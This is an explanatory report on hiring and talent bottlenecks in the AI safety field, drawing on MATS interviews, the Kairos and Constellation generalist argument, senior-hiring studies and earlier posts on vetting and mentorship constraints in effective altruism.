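MATS Research interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. It promised them anonymity and published a merged account of their views, so readers can't tell how many people held each one. The study sorted researchers into three types:

- Connectors create new research directions by linking theory to experiments.
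- Iterators run experiments quickly, usually within an existing direction.
- Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers, but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating.

Demand for the types depended on the employer.

| Employer or setting | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
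| Technical organisations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The large companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted people to run them. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's ideas and needed staff to test them, so they had little use for a second Connector. As these organisations approached 20 staff, they began to need managers. Funders of independent researchers had plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals within a few promising directions and fewer speculative new ones.

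Many newcomers were preparing for work that didn't match the open roles. MATS Research noted that large numbers of aspiring Connectors applied to its fellowship and similar programmes, while few organisations wanted to hire one without a strong record. One interviewee complained of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. This is a clear skill mismatch, because these applicants might be able and committed but still not suit the available jobs.

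The study also described recruiting Connectors from outside the field as almost impossible, since the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a long time doing it. An Iterator from another field might need six months or more of extra training. Amplifiers were plentiful in other fields, and organisations often hired them successfully with little previous exposure to AI safety, but too few were arriving to meet demand.

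A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the ranking for large companies. The team, which studies what happens inside AI models, considered managers its most important hires. One of the study's contributors replied that each manager makes room for another five to ten Iterators, so the field can need more Iterators than managers even where each manager is worth more. Interviewees typically wanted 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and only one or two Connectors. Rankings by number of vacancies and by the value of one hire can therefore differ, and a job seeker needs to know which one an employer is using.

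The study's other weakness is that it asked only existing organisations what they needed. Another commenter compared this to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. If the field needs many new organisations, it might need many more Connectors to start them, but the study could not interview organisations that did not exist yet.

### How demand had changed by late 2025

When MATS interviewed employers and funders again in late 2025, technical organisations still preferred Iterators. But most of them expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine work of running experiments. Demand for Amplifiers was growing too, especially in governance.

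John Teichman, who conducted the new interviews, had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up. His impression was that the three types were still useful but that the emphasis was shifting. The large AI companies still wanted Iterators, but increasingly they also looked for some of a Connector's strengths, or at least exceptional research taste. Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions, scope a project and set priorities without constant guidance. The interviewees considered it perhaps the most important skill that candidates lacked, and the hardest to teach.

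Another gap was in experience with the large codebases that AI companies maintain. Companies treat safety research and building its results into a product as separate jobs. In product work, a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. This work calls for senior software engineers, and companies usually choose them from their existing staff. A fellow who has run good experiments may still lack the years of industry experience it requires.

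MATS's priorities also changed. After the 2024 study, it planned to favour Iterators when choosing fellows, partly because they were comparatively easy to identify, train and place. About 18 months later, Ryan Kidd, who had managed the study, told the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers were the "low hanging fruit" of fieldbuilding. A student who trained to meet the demand of 2024 could therefore finish just as employers began to want something else.

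### The argument that generalists are the largest gap

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation's *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* argued that the field had trained too few people for non-research work. The argument drew on two years of running training programmes, experience of hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. Constellation hosts AI safety researchers and organisations in Berkeley and runs the Astra fellowship.

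They counted about seven fellowships that prepared people for work outside research, which would produce around 300 fellows in 2026, and more than 20 research fellowships, which would produce 2,000 to 2,500. Research vacancies often attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Vacancies outside research often attracted hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five met the core requirements of strong commitment, meaningful field context and general competence.

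Kairos and Constellation claimed that generalists were harder to find than researchers, and that the lack of generalists did more to stop the field from turning money and ideas into results. They declined to compare how much good a generalist and a researcher each do. They also thought the field was gaining less from each additional researcher, particularly outside the top 10%.

"Generalist" covers a wide range of work. The two organisations now run the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists, and *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes its first participants. One became chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation and spent most of his time on recruiting, from writing job descriptions to approaching candidates. Another interviewed more than ten managers in the field and used their answers to build a series of management workshops.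 Two more organised a three-day event for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. A fourth project, to build tools and benchmarks for research on the welfare of AI models, would have fitted into many research fellowships.

Employers don't ask for knowledge of the field in all of this work. Kairos and Constellation distinguished "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft ops", such as programme management and managing talent. They thought an experienced accountant or lawyer could usually do a hard ops job without knowing much about AI safety. Someone in a soft ops job has to recognise which opportunities are worth pursuing, and they argued that an outsider would miss some of them.

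Zurek makes a similar case for fieldbuilders in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. They have to judge which skills the field will need when they recruit and train newcomers, or which organisations achieve something that would not otherwise happen when they advise donors. She thinks these judgments require knowledge that nobody can bring from another field or pick up in a reading group.

### How strong are the figures?

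The comparison of fellowships is weak evidence of a shortage of generalists. Kairos and Constellation also estimated that a few hundred people did non-research work in AI safety, compared with a few thousand researchers. If that means roughly one generalist for every ten researchers, then 300 generalist fellows and 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows are about in proportion, or generalists are even slightly overrepresented. Whether there is a shortage depends on how many vacancies there were for each group, and Kairos and Constellation gave no figures for that.

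However, the 300 fellows include journalists, founders, communicators, policy staff and university group organisers, and many of the organisers still intend to become researchers. None of the seven programmes was mainly for operations staff. Kairos and Constellation estimated that the existing fieldbuilding routes led to only five to ten hires a year. There may therefore be a severe shortage in particular jobs that the total doesn't show.

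Their most striking figure, zero to five qualified applicants, comes from their own experience and from anecdotes about organisations they did not name. According to a footnote, the non-research vacancies came mainly from fieldbuilding non-profits and other non-profits that wanted more context than an introductory course provides. They had partly selected jobs that required field context, so it is unsurprising that few applicants had enough. The figure describes those jobs well, but it doesn't measure how many applicants could have done the work after some training.

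Both organisations also stood to gain if readers agreed. The April post announced the Generator Residency and invited applications. Later in 2026 Kairos repeated the argument when it announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, and advertised ten kinds of job on its team. It also reported that other organisations had begun to respond, and that MATS had created a track for founders and fieldbuilders and new programmes such as Gen Stream had appeared.

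The argument may still be right. Kairos also runs SPAR, a large research programme, so it had little to gain from saying that additional researchers were becoming less valuable. Organisations that train and place people are among the few with direct knowledge of many hiring rounds, but they tend to see shortages that a training programme could fix. Employers also have an interest, because it is easier to blame applicants' skills than their own low pay or poor selection.

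### Skills for governance work

MATS found in late 2025 that the clearest skills gap in governance was policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed, how Congress differed from the executive branch, or how officials made policy. They could learn some of this by reading, but interviewees said that judging political timing, working with both parties and getting a proposal through a bureaucracy took practice. Interviewees also wanted people who could explain technical matters in short memos, work with opponents and accept partial wins. These conclusions rest on only a few governance interviews.

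Sam Clarke's *Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023), which drew on an earlier set of interviews, found a particular shortage of technical researchers who could work on questions that nobody had yet defined clearly. This work takes expertise in a subject such as computer hardware or information security, and the strategic judgement to work out what the question should be. Zurek likewise reports that newer, unpublished data suggest a strong need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators.

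Her list of governance skills, compiled from five posts, ranges from building relationships across the political spectrum to knowing China's AI industry. She notes that most jobs need only some of these skills. An employer that asks for both technical depth and years in government will still find very few candidates, because the same arithmetic applies as for the employer with 400 applicants.

The work does seem to need this experience more than many generalist jobs need field context. Someone who is wrong about which committee controls a bill can waste months on good technical advice, and an AI safety organisation of researchers may have nobody who could teach them. MATS's interviewees therefore recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, and valued these placements far more than policy projects done in isolation.

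But people in AI safety do not always welcome government experience. A reader of *New talent is coming to AI safety*, with a public health career of more than 20 years, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former officials were too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI work. The reader replied that public health staff constantly make decisions with too little information. This is one person's account, and it did not concern a specific vacancy. If the attitude is common, though, some employers are turning away the experience that governance organisations say they lack.

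### Missing skills and missing credentials

Employers can't observe most skills directly, so they look for signs of them. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, an August 2025 forum post that anticipated much of the generalist argument, described two hypothetical candidates for a senior job managing people. One had completed MATS and risen from researcher to research manager. The other had a business degree and had managed people at a technology company before discovering AI safety in mid-career. The post argued that many employers would consider the MATS graduate more committed, although the fellowship is a normal step in a research career and doesn't necessarily show unusual dedication.

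In the comments, someone with long experience of hiring said they would also choose the former researcher, but for a different reason. They said they could train a researcher to be an adequate manager, but could not give the other candidate enough technical understanding to set good priorities. A former civil servant who teaches mathematics agreed. They had once taught technical skills to non-technical people at an effective altruist organisation, and all of them dropped out. The post's author said the first reply had changed their mind. This is a good argument for wanting technical knowledge in a person who decides which research to pursue, but recruiters and events managers make few such decisions.

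The same hirer admitted that familiar credentials help, because employers know what MATS is and what doing well there looks like. The hirer recalled four past recruits who had looked less committed to effective altruism than either imagined candidate. Two or three of them might have been rejected if the person reading their CVs had not recognised what made them stand out.

The interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety* suggest that such cases are not rare. Five people on the hiring side described questions meant to test values that mostly measured familiarity with the community, such as which events candidates had attended and whether they knew its vocabulary. One person who helps match candidates with employers had instructions to look for taste, judgement and a unique online presence, but no shared definition of any of them. Three organisations said they had trouble interpreting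 credentials from outside the field.

Applicants respond by collecting the signs of skill they think employers want. In *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026), a freelance web designer described six months of volunteering on two AI safety websites, taking courses and attending events, with no confirmed paid contract by June. The designer had doubts about the repeated advice to write publicly about AI safety, and so did a commenter who was trying to hire generalists. The commenter thought applicants should instead show that they had succeeded at the kind of work they wanted to do, but added that this can be hard in generalist jobs. A recruiter, for example, may find it easier to write about recruiting than to prove they are good at it.

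Some apparent skill gaps are real, though CVs can be a poor guide to who has the skills. One organisation in the *New talent* interviews found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Another candidate, whose background was a less obvious match for the job, did well by setting priorities, being thorough and using independent judgement.

### Could an outsider learn the context in weeks?

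Several people who run AI safety organisations have said in interviews that a competent senior professional can learn enough about the field in weeks to do most generalist jobs. One described a recruit with no AI safety experience who did this and then made the organisation much more efficient. An operations specialist at a think tank that covers dozens of subjects made the same point in a comment on the Kairos and Constellation post, and thought two or three weeks could be enough for a really good manager.

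One of the post's authors replied that it can take months, and that newcomers often never reach the level they need. In a small organisation, a programme manager makes strategic decisions almost every week, and newcomers often start with mistaken ideas about the field's priorities. The author accepted that larger organisations, which have more specialised jobs, could hire outsiders more easily. Another commenter, who organises AI safety courses, had struggled when hiring from outside because context turned out to matter a lot. The commenter's organisation had found many of its best staff by watching which volunteers got things done.

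The two sides may partly be describing different jobs. Someone who runs payroll, books venues or manages a budget may need only a few weeks to learn the work, while someone who decides which applicants a fellowship should admit may need much longer. The 2024 MATS study offers the optimists some support, because its interviewees' organisations had often successfully hired Amplifiers who had little exposure to AI safety. But learning on the job takes colleagues' time, and a small organisation may have none to spare even if the recruit learns fast.

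None of these accounts compares how outsiders and insiders perform after the same few months in the same kind of job. Employers that reject outsiders based on their CVs can't make that comparison, but they could learn something by giving a few promising outsiders a short briefing and then the same work test as everyone else.

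## Are there too few senior people?

Many experienced professionals want to work in AI safety, yet employers report that senior posts are among the hardest to fill. Both can be true because people mean different things by "senior". There is reasonable evidence of a shortage of research managers and heads of operations, but very little evidence about leaders and founders.

### Four kinds of seniority

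An employer looking for a senior person may want one or more of these:

- Professional experience: years of work in any field, especially managing people, budgets or large projects.
- Field experience: years of work in AI safety itself.
- Research judgement: research taste, or knowing which questions are worth studying.
- Trusted reputation: a record that other organisations in the field know about and believe.

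People often have one kind of seniority without the others. A hospital's director of operations may have 20 years of professional experience and none of the other kinds. A 28-year-old researcher may have spent six years in AI safety and earned other organisations' trust without ever managing anyone. A physics professor may have excellent judgement about physics that nobody has tested on AI safety. The field could have a hundred applicants like the hospital director and still have nobody to lead a research team.

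Rapid growth makes field experience scarce. If a field grows by 30% a year and nobody leaves, only 27% of its members (1 ÷ 1.3⁵) have been in it for at least five years. At 50% a year, the share falls to 13%. Employers described this scarcity to BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. Its *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* notes that relatively few people can claim five years in the field. An organisation that hires one of them will often be taking that person from another AI safety group.

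The employers BlueDot spoke to were willing to accept people with strong records outside AI safety if they had thought seriously about AI risk. BlueDot's example of a research lead is a recognised expert who can take a study from the first question to publication and already has collaborators. That profile requires research judgement and a reputation, but not years of experience in AI safety.

Judgement is hard to assess quickly. Employers told MATS Research in late 2025 that a three-month fellowship project was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who did well only under close supervision. They also expected AI to make experience more valuable, because senior engineers could tell when an AI tool had designed a program badly, while juniors often accepted the code and had to rewrite it later. They expected to want fewer juniors for routine technical work within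 two to five years. AI tools have improved a lot since those interviews, so demand for juniors may be falling faster than employers expected, or the tools may now need less correction from anyone.

A candidate's reputation depends on who vouches for them. MATS Research found that employers gave the most weight to having worked with the candidate themselves, or to a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors praise all their students. The hospital director may have dozens of impressive referees, but an AI safety employer will probably know none of them.

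### Experienced people trying to enter

The 2026 study *New talent is coming to AI safety* looked at this problem mainly from the applicants' side. It drew on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to enter the field, and with seven organisation leaders and people who work on hiring or matching candidates to jobs. The professionals had worked for about 15 years on average, and some for more than 30, in areas such as technology, law, government and healthcare.

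Thirteen people described the move as the most complicated career change they had ever made. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and other preparation. One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. The candidate would have expected a less demanding process for a higher-level job in another industry. Another candidate spent weeks on applications and tests, then had a final interview with someone who didn't know what the candidate had submitted.

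Seven of the 18 came to feel that carrying on was unsustainable. Five had put their energy into their own projects or organisations, and three more were exploring doing so.

Employers gave mixed accounts of the applicants. One leader was "so impressed" by their operations backgrounds, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. That is far more than Kairos and Constellation reported, but looking ready for the next stage is a lower standard than meeting a job's core requirements. Other employers received CVs that matched the advertisement too closely to be believable. One recruiter phoned applicants and found that some could not talk about the experience listed on their CVs.

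The study found it hard to reconcile the field's calls for more professionals, the hundreds of applications for single posts, the vacancies that last for months, and the belief that little time may remain before AI becomes dangerous. The first three are consistent if applicants have professional experience but employers want field experience, judgement or a trusted reputation. The fourth is harder to reconcile, because if the next few years matter most, an eight-month search uses up a large part of them. An employer could reply that a shorter deadline also leaves less time to recover from a bad hire.

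### Signals that employers cannot read

The study's main explanation is that AI safety employers and outside professionals rely on different signs of ability. The field's hiring habits came from effective altruism and universities, so employers recognise certain fellowships, events and ways of talking. People from other industries offer promotions, budgets and job titles as evidence, which these employers may struggle to interpret.

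Applicants were just as confused. Nine said they didn't know which signals mattered. One, with ten years in product development, was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. This person suspected that such a test would favour people too independent to want a job. Another had spent about 15 years in senior digital product roles, but some organisations could not think of a use for those skills. Someone else rewrote their career history for each application, depending on whether the employer seemed to care more about commitment or competence.

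Eight accounts also described interviewers who were still working out how to assess staff for functions such as operations and communications. In one case, an employer advertised a job that required one set of skills, then gave candidates a work test that measured a different set.

A simple calculation shows why applicants with unfamiliar CVs do badly. Suppose one applicant in ten is suitable, and suitable applicants are five times as likely as the others to hold a certain credential. An employer who knows this should estimate about a 36% chance that an applicant with the credential is suitable, while an employer who doesn't know what the credential means will leave the estimate at 10%. With hundreds of applications to sort, the second employer will probably reject that applicant in the first round, despite finding nothing wrong with them.

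This explanation is plausible, but the study can't show how common the problem is. The sample was small and had more than twice as many applicants as people on the hiring side. Most of the applicants came forward after an earlier article by the same interviewers on how hard it was for generalists to enter the field, so people with frustrating experiences were probably more likely to take part. The interviewers said in that article that they were trying to make the same move themselves. They also did not separate applicants who had found work from those still looking. The employers who rejected these applicants did not give their side, so some rejections may have had good reasons that went unreported.

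### Which senior posts are hard to fill?

The clearest reports of a shortage concern management and operations. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys of AI safety organisations, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker. The organisations said they struggled most to find chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations and senior managers of programmes or people. Demand may rise, since some donors hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the coming years. One non-profit planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year.

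Not all of these jobs require a long career. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) summarised a survey of 38 leaders, who had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. But Barnes concluded that nobody needed ten years of experience to contribute. Several leaders thought that one to three years of building a relevant skill, plus a course or fellowship, could be enough for jobs outside technical research. The shortage of chiefs of staff therefore seems to be mostly a shortage of people who can build organisations and also know the field.

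Research managers are hard to find partly because few people want the job. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), based on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, describes research management as a substantial bottleneck. The work requires management experience, good interpersonal skills and some familiarity with the research, but not being a great researcher. Project managers and executive coaches can do it well. However, people who care about AI risk usually want to do research. An expert quoted in the career guide gave the same reason for good programme managers being much harder to find than researchers.

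*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests why this preference persists. In most companies and political parties, people compete for leadership because it brings more money and status. In AI safety, someone who could do technical research often gains little by leading an organisation instead, and takes on more risk and responsibility. If that is right, better pay and recognition for managers might draw capable people already in the field into management.

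### Committed juniors or experienced outsiders

Zurek reports that employers hiring for senior operations jobs usually want someone both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". Her evidence is anecdotal and comes from five interviews and other unpublished data. Some of the seniors who seem uncommitted may just be unfamiliar with the field. Someone who has just left a well-paid job to work on AI risk could easily fail interview questions that are meant to test values but mainly test knowledge of the community.

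According to 80,000 Hours, many organisations have preferred to train and promote early-career staff rather than hire senior people from outside, and some funders do much the same with young grantmakers. One expert would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy, such as how to budget if powerful AI might arrive soon.

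Filling a vacancy by promotion can hide a shortage. A researcher who becomes head of operations may do the job poorly for years while the organisation reports no empty posts. But some organisations have solved the problem. The leader of one small, established research group said that finding operations staff was not among its main challenges, because it had found its latest recruit through a personal referral.

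Advice to experienced outsiders is inconsistent. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours told readers that anyone who had managed and expanded a team of at least 30 could make a big difference at a leading AI safety organisation, even without much direct experience of AI. The later career guide warns that even people with impressive CVs will probably have to learn more about AI safety before they get a job. It describes a "chicken and egg" problem, in which recruiters want proof that candidates have made good strategic decisions about AI safety, but outsiders have few chances to make them.

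### Leaders and founders

The most senior posts have the least data. Zurek suspects that the field has too few leaders, and has heard of a few organisations that spent a long time looking for one, but she found no systematic evidence. When a leader leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may take over out of duty, so outsiders see no vacancy. In a 2024 survey connected with the Meta Coordination Forum, respondents expected leadership and strategy skills to be the most valuable to recruit for, but the question covered effective altruism as a whole, and AI safety may differ.

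It is even less clear whether the field has too few founders. 80,000 Hours says that it does, and that there is plenty of money for new organisations, particularly companies working on AI security or on understanding how models work internally. Zurek guesses that at most a few dozen AI safety organisations start each year, and that perhaps only a few achieve much. She knew of no incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) that had published evidence of a lack of promising founders. There may be enough founders but too little support for them. Incubators could help settle this by publishing how many funded places they leave empty and how many good applicants they turn away.

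### Scarcity or reluctance to hire outsiders?

Employers may be causing some of the shortage themselves. Seven of the professionals in the *New talent* study thought that hiring in the field was too cautious, and some employers reportedly said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. The interviewees contrasted this caution with the field's willingness to take risks with grants.

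Employers may also miss senior people by waiting for them to apply. Successful managers usually change jobs when a recruiter or former colleague approaches them, and few will compete with hundreds of strangers or give up a job for a three-month fellowship. A forum post, *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, argues that AI safety groups should seek such people out. Its model is Praxis, an event whose organisers looked up the best competitive debaters of the past decade, invited them to two days of talks with some reading beforehand, and then helped those who were interested apply for jobs and programmes. The post proposes doing the same for mid-career professionals, who it says could learn enough about AI safety from a week of reading and a weekend workshop. Praxis shows that organisers can find talented outsiders without an open call, but debating champions are not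 experienced managers, and the post doesn't report whether any of them did well in the field.

One reader replied that demanding routes into AI safety may be useful because they select for commitment, although they also exclude people with family obligations. The reader also doubted that outsiders could pick up the field's different ways of thinking so quickly.

Employers have a similar worry about strategy. 80,000 Hours explains that a team which expects a catastrophe within ten years will spend money and choose priorities differently from an ordinary non-profit. A head of operations who privately thinks that forecast is absurd might sign a ten-year office lease or build up staff too slowly. One commenter on *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”*, which is about effective altruist organisations in general, warned that hiring people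 who don't share the mission can cause drift that starts small but becomes significant. The commenter agreed, though, that professionalism matters more as an organisation grows.

Experienced people can be reluctant too. An anonymous manager who had been approached about several senior operations jobs at effective altruist organisations didn't apply for many of them. Some of the job descriptions were mostly routine administration. One hiring manager more or less said that someone without a technical background should stay out of the biggest strategic decisions, which makes a job unattractive to a person who has spent years making such decisions elsewhere.

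The employers' best argument is that a bad hire takes up salary and colleagues' time, and the organisation then has to run another search. MATS Research found that technical organisations felt they couldn't risk a bad hire because they had so few senior people to supervise anyone who struggled.

Whether an employer should hire an outsider or wait for an insider depends on how likely the outsider is to succeed. Suppose an employer can hire an outsider now, or wait eight months for an insider who is certain to succeed. If the outsider is equally good, the employer gains eight months of useful work. If the outsider has a 50% chance of success, hiring now is worthwhile as long as a failure would lose the employer less than eight months of useful work, including the delay to the next search. At an 80% chance, the limit rises to 32 months, and at 20% it falls to two. Nobody has published success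 rates for outsiders in AI safety, so employers are relying on a few memorable cases. If the ideal insider never appears, waiting is worse than in this example.

Caution in hiring is most justified for people who will set an organisation's direction, because a poor choice can waste years of other people's work. Research leads are also scarce, because judgement about AI safety takes time to develop and is hard to recognise in an outsider. Leaving a post empty for months is harder to justify when the job is mainly to run finances, hiring or events, which many outsiders have done well elsewhere.

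Employers can also limit the harm from hiring mistakes. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that part-time contracts and consulting were an underused, low-risk way to try people out. The employer sees someone's real work before committing, and an experienced person can learn about the field without first giving up a career.

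## Is there too little capacity to assess and train newcomers?

Assessing newcomers and training them both take staff time, but an organisation may have plenty of capacity for one and little for the other. In 2019, grantmakers disagreed about whether a lack of vetting was holding up new projects. Reports of too little supervision are more consistent, at least in technical research, though nearly all come from employers and the programmes that supply them with staff.

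### Alfrink's case for a shortage of vetting

On 9 March 2019, Toon Alfrink published *EA is vetting-constrained* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He first signed it "EA person" because he was criticising organisations that might fund projects he was involved in. The post covers effective altruism as a whole, and he presented his argument only as a personal impression.

Alfrink was puzzled that few new organisations were getting funds. The community's donors had billions of dollars, and many talented people wanted to work in the community but could not find jobs. He estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations would gladly use the money to hire those people, and he knew at least five of the founders himself.

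He thought the missing ingredient was a way for funders to tell whether a stranger could do what they promised. Companies review their employees' performance, and universities rely on prestige and rough measures of quality. For new projects, effective altruism relied on grantmakers who studied each proposal. If they were not backing new organisations, Alfrink saw two possible reasons:

- High standards: grantmakers thought the new organisations were not good enough, and perhaps that weak projects would damage the movement's reputation.
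- A vetting bottleneck: grantmakers had too few staff to find out whether the organisations were good enough, so the safest choice was to wait or to fund an established group.

He expected both high standards and a lack of staff time to play a part. The balance matters because a funder with very high standards that doubles its staff will mostly reject people faster, while one that lacked time will make more grants.

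Alfrink's evidence was mainly two anecdotes. One funder interviewed a new organisation and rejected it, explaining that it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and so relied more on references. Another new organisation approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which admitted that it could not review the application properly, postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays, and had still not made one. Both stories fit the vetting explanation, but two cases can't show how common the problem was. Alfrink also complained that EA Funds, which pools individual donations and passes them on as grants, mostly made safe bets. A commenter replied that this was true of the August 2018 grants Alfrink had linked to, but that the next two rounds had included less established projects.

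Alfrink wanted funders to expand their vetting and support more organisations, which would employ the people who could not find work. That last step assumes that a new organisation has someone who can manage and teach its recruits.

### What grantmakers replied

Denise Melchin managed the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects meant to strengthen the effective altruism community. She had just run its first open application round and had received far fewer proposals than she expected, so she could have spent more time on each. The fund supported about a quarter of them. She was fairly confident that another half fell short, and when she looked into borderline cases, she usually kept her initial judgment, so more vetting would have changed little. In her view, the fund lacked mentoring and active efforts to find people who might start projects. A year later, she reported that this was still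 true, with about 12 applications per round.

Claire Zabel, who made grants at Open Philanthropy, thought Alfrink was roughly right but found the word "vetting" too narrow. In her view, funders had already made some of the easiest grants, and each further one took more effort. Sometimes the case was confusing, the funder did not know the people, or the team was inexperienced and needed advice. Sometimes the team had a goal Open Philanthropy did not want to fund, and the two sides had to talk until one changed its mind. Often a person had only a vague idea and needed help to sharpen it, plan the project and find colleagues. Zabel suspected that lowering the bar for funding would do harm, though she could not easily explain why. She wanted the movement to develop more experienced people who could make grants and mentor new projects.

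Another commenter thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior people with expertise and good judgement. A grantmaker assessing a new organisation that works partly on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) often has to consult specialists, and junior specialists hesitate to endorse anything ambitious. Extra grantmakers would therefore help less than expected, because they would all be waiting for the same few experts. Someone else objected that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in the fields they invest in, and judge projects largely by the strength of the founding team. That seems a fair reply for a community project or a jobs website, but it is weaker for alignment research, where a capable team can spend years on work that turns out not to matter.

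These replies contradict one another less than they seem to. Melchin was describing one small fund and said that other areas differed, while the argument about senior experts concerned AI alignment and other projects aimed at the long term. Zabel's grants needed the same people for vetting and for mentoring. Another commenter gave a reason to doubt that Alfrink's two hypotheses are separate. The amount of vetting a funder needs depends on its bar, from none if there is no bar to more than anyone could provide if the bar is impossibly high. A funder can therefore create its own vetting shortage by demanding more certainty, and this commenter thought that funders were doing so.

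Funders also have to train their own staff. Someone who suspected they would make a good grantmaker asked Zabel, in a reply, whether such people were really scarce or whether funders couldn't make use of more of them. The answer was a guess that the limit was the capacity to manage, mentor and vet grantmakers. Seven years later, when by one estimate 30 to 60 people worldwide made AI safety grants, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* offered a similar guess. The funder Longview Philanthropy had grown from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Zurek thought that growing much faster might lower quality.

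Alfrink revisited his post in 2021 and found the problem more pressing, since even more money was going unspent. He had recently asked a fund to support an unusual project, which he gave a 20% chance of approval. The fund rejected it without giving reasons. He calculated that the rejection gave him only about 0.3 bits of information, because he had already thought it 80% likely (log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32). Applicants who know a grantmaker personally can find out what the funder wants, and he suspected that this was why they seemed to do better.

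Alfrink proposed that funders make small first grants easy for newcomers to get, talk to them regularly, and stop paying once they no longer believed in the project. One of his backers had done this, meeting him for about an hour a month. When the backer withdrew, Alfrink finally had the information he needed to give up. A funder who learns by watching the work needs less certainty at the start, but grantmakers must spend more time on each grant later.

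### Vetting a project and vetting an applicant

Alfrink's argument is about vetting projects, but people often cite vetting shortages to explain why individuals can't get jobs. Funders decide whether to give money to a team with a plan, while employers decide whether one person should join a team that will have to work with them every day.

One commenter on his post noticed that Alfrink's founders and a job seeker had nearly opposite complaints. The founders said that funders barely looked at them and went by prestige. The job seeker, who had a very prestigious CV, had just described spending months on tests and interviews and still being rejected. The commenter did not know why hiring and grantmaking should differ. A likely reason is that an employer can give every candidate for a job the same test, while proposals to a funder have too little in common for that.

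Thorough vetting can take a lot of time. Open Philanthropy's search for research analysts lasted from February to December 2018, and Muehlhauser called it one of the organisation's top priorities for the year.

Large fellowships have the opposite problem. At 20 minutes each, a first reading of the 2,203 applications for the summer 2026 MATS cohort would take one person 734 hours, or about 18 working weeks. More readers would help only up to a point, because even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes. Zurek also reports that fellowship organisers are usually sceptical of letting language models review CVs, except to remove obvious mismatches.

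Much of this vetting is duplicated. A commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* pointed out that organisations repeatedly run full hiring processes for very similar skills. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* asked why employers made so little use of shared lists of candidates, and a reader of *New talent is coming to AI safety* suggested joint recruitment rounds and lists of people who had already qualified. Zurek suggests that someone who narrowly misses a place on one programme could go straight to the second round of another. Sharing results would save vetting time and take little effort, though similar programmes can have different requirements, and it would not create more places for the people who qualify.

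A lack of vetting time also favours people whom employers already know. *Your goal isn't really to get a job* explains that one candidate known to be very good can be worth more to an employer than a group whose skills might be better on average but are hard to verify, because the employer can hire the known candidate but may never manage to choose from the group.

### Raemon on networks and mentors

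Shortly before Alfrink's post, Raemon, who works on the discussion site LessWrong, offered a different explanation in *Dealing with Network Constraints (My Model of EA Careers)*. Raemon thought effective altruism was short of talent, management and mentorship, and called the movement "network constrained". In Raemon's view, newcomers struggled to get in mainly because too few experienced people had time to get to know them.

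Raemon's main example was a small new project. It may need someone to build a website, deal with taxes or sit through dull meetings, all of which an ordinarily competent person could do. But the founders have neither the money nor the time for a proper search, so they start working with people they know. The LessWrong team grew this way. Raemon joined when it had two people, who already had a good idea of Raemon's abilities. It then hired roughly one person a year until it reached five. Raemon guessed that these colleagues were between the 60th and 90th percentiles of the community in overall competence. They stood out because they had a lot of context, which came partly from reading but depended heavily on conversations with more experienced people.

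Such a system can absorb newcomers only slowly. Raemon roughly estimated that 5 to 30 organisations were together hiring 5 to 100 people a year. Newcomers could start projects together, which would create more places for others to join. But they would make mistakes that more experienced people would avoid, and they would eventually need guidance from the same busy mentors.

In *Mentorship, Management, and Mysterious Old Wizards*, Raemon (2021) distinguished three kinds of help. Mentors teach skills and explain how the field works. Managers decide what an organisation needs to do and who should do it. "Mysterious old wizards" are respected people who seek someone out and tell them they are capable of more, as Gandalf does for Bilbo in *The Hobbit*. An hour of such encouragement may be enough, while mentoring and management take continuing effort. Raemon acknowledged that an attempt to check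 whether wizards made a difference had been inconclusive.

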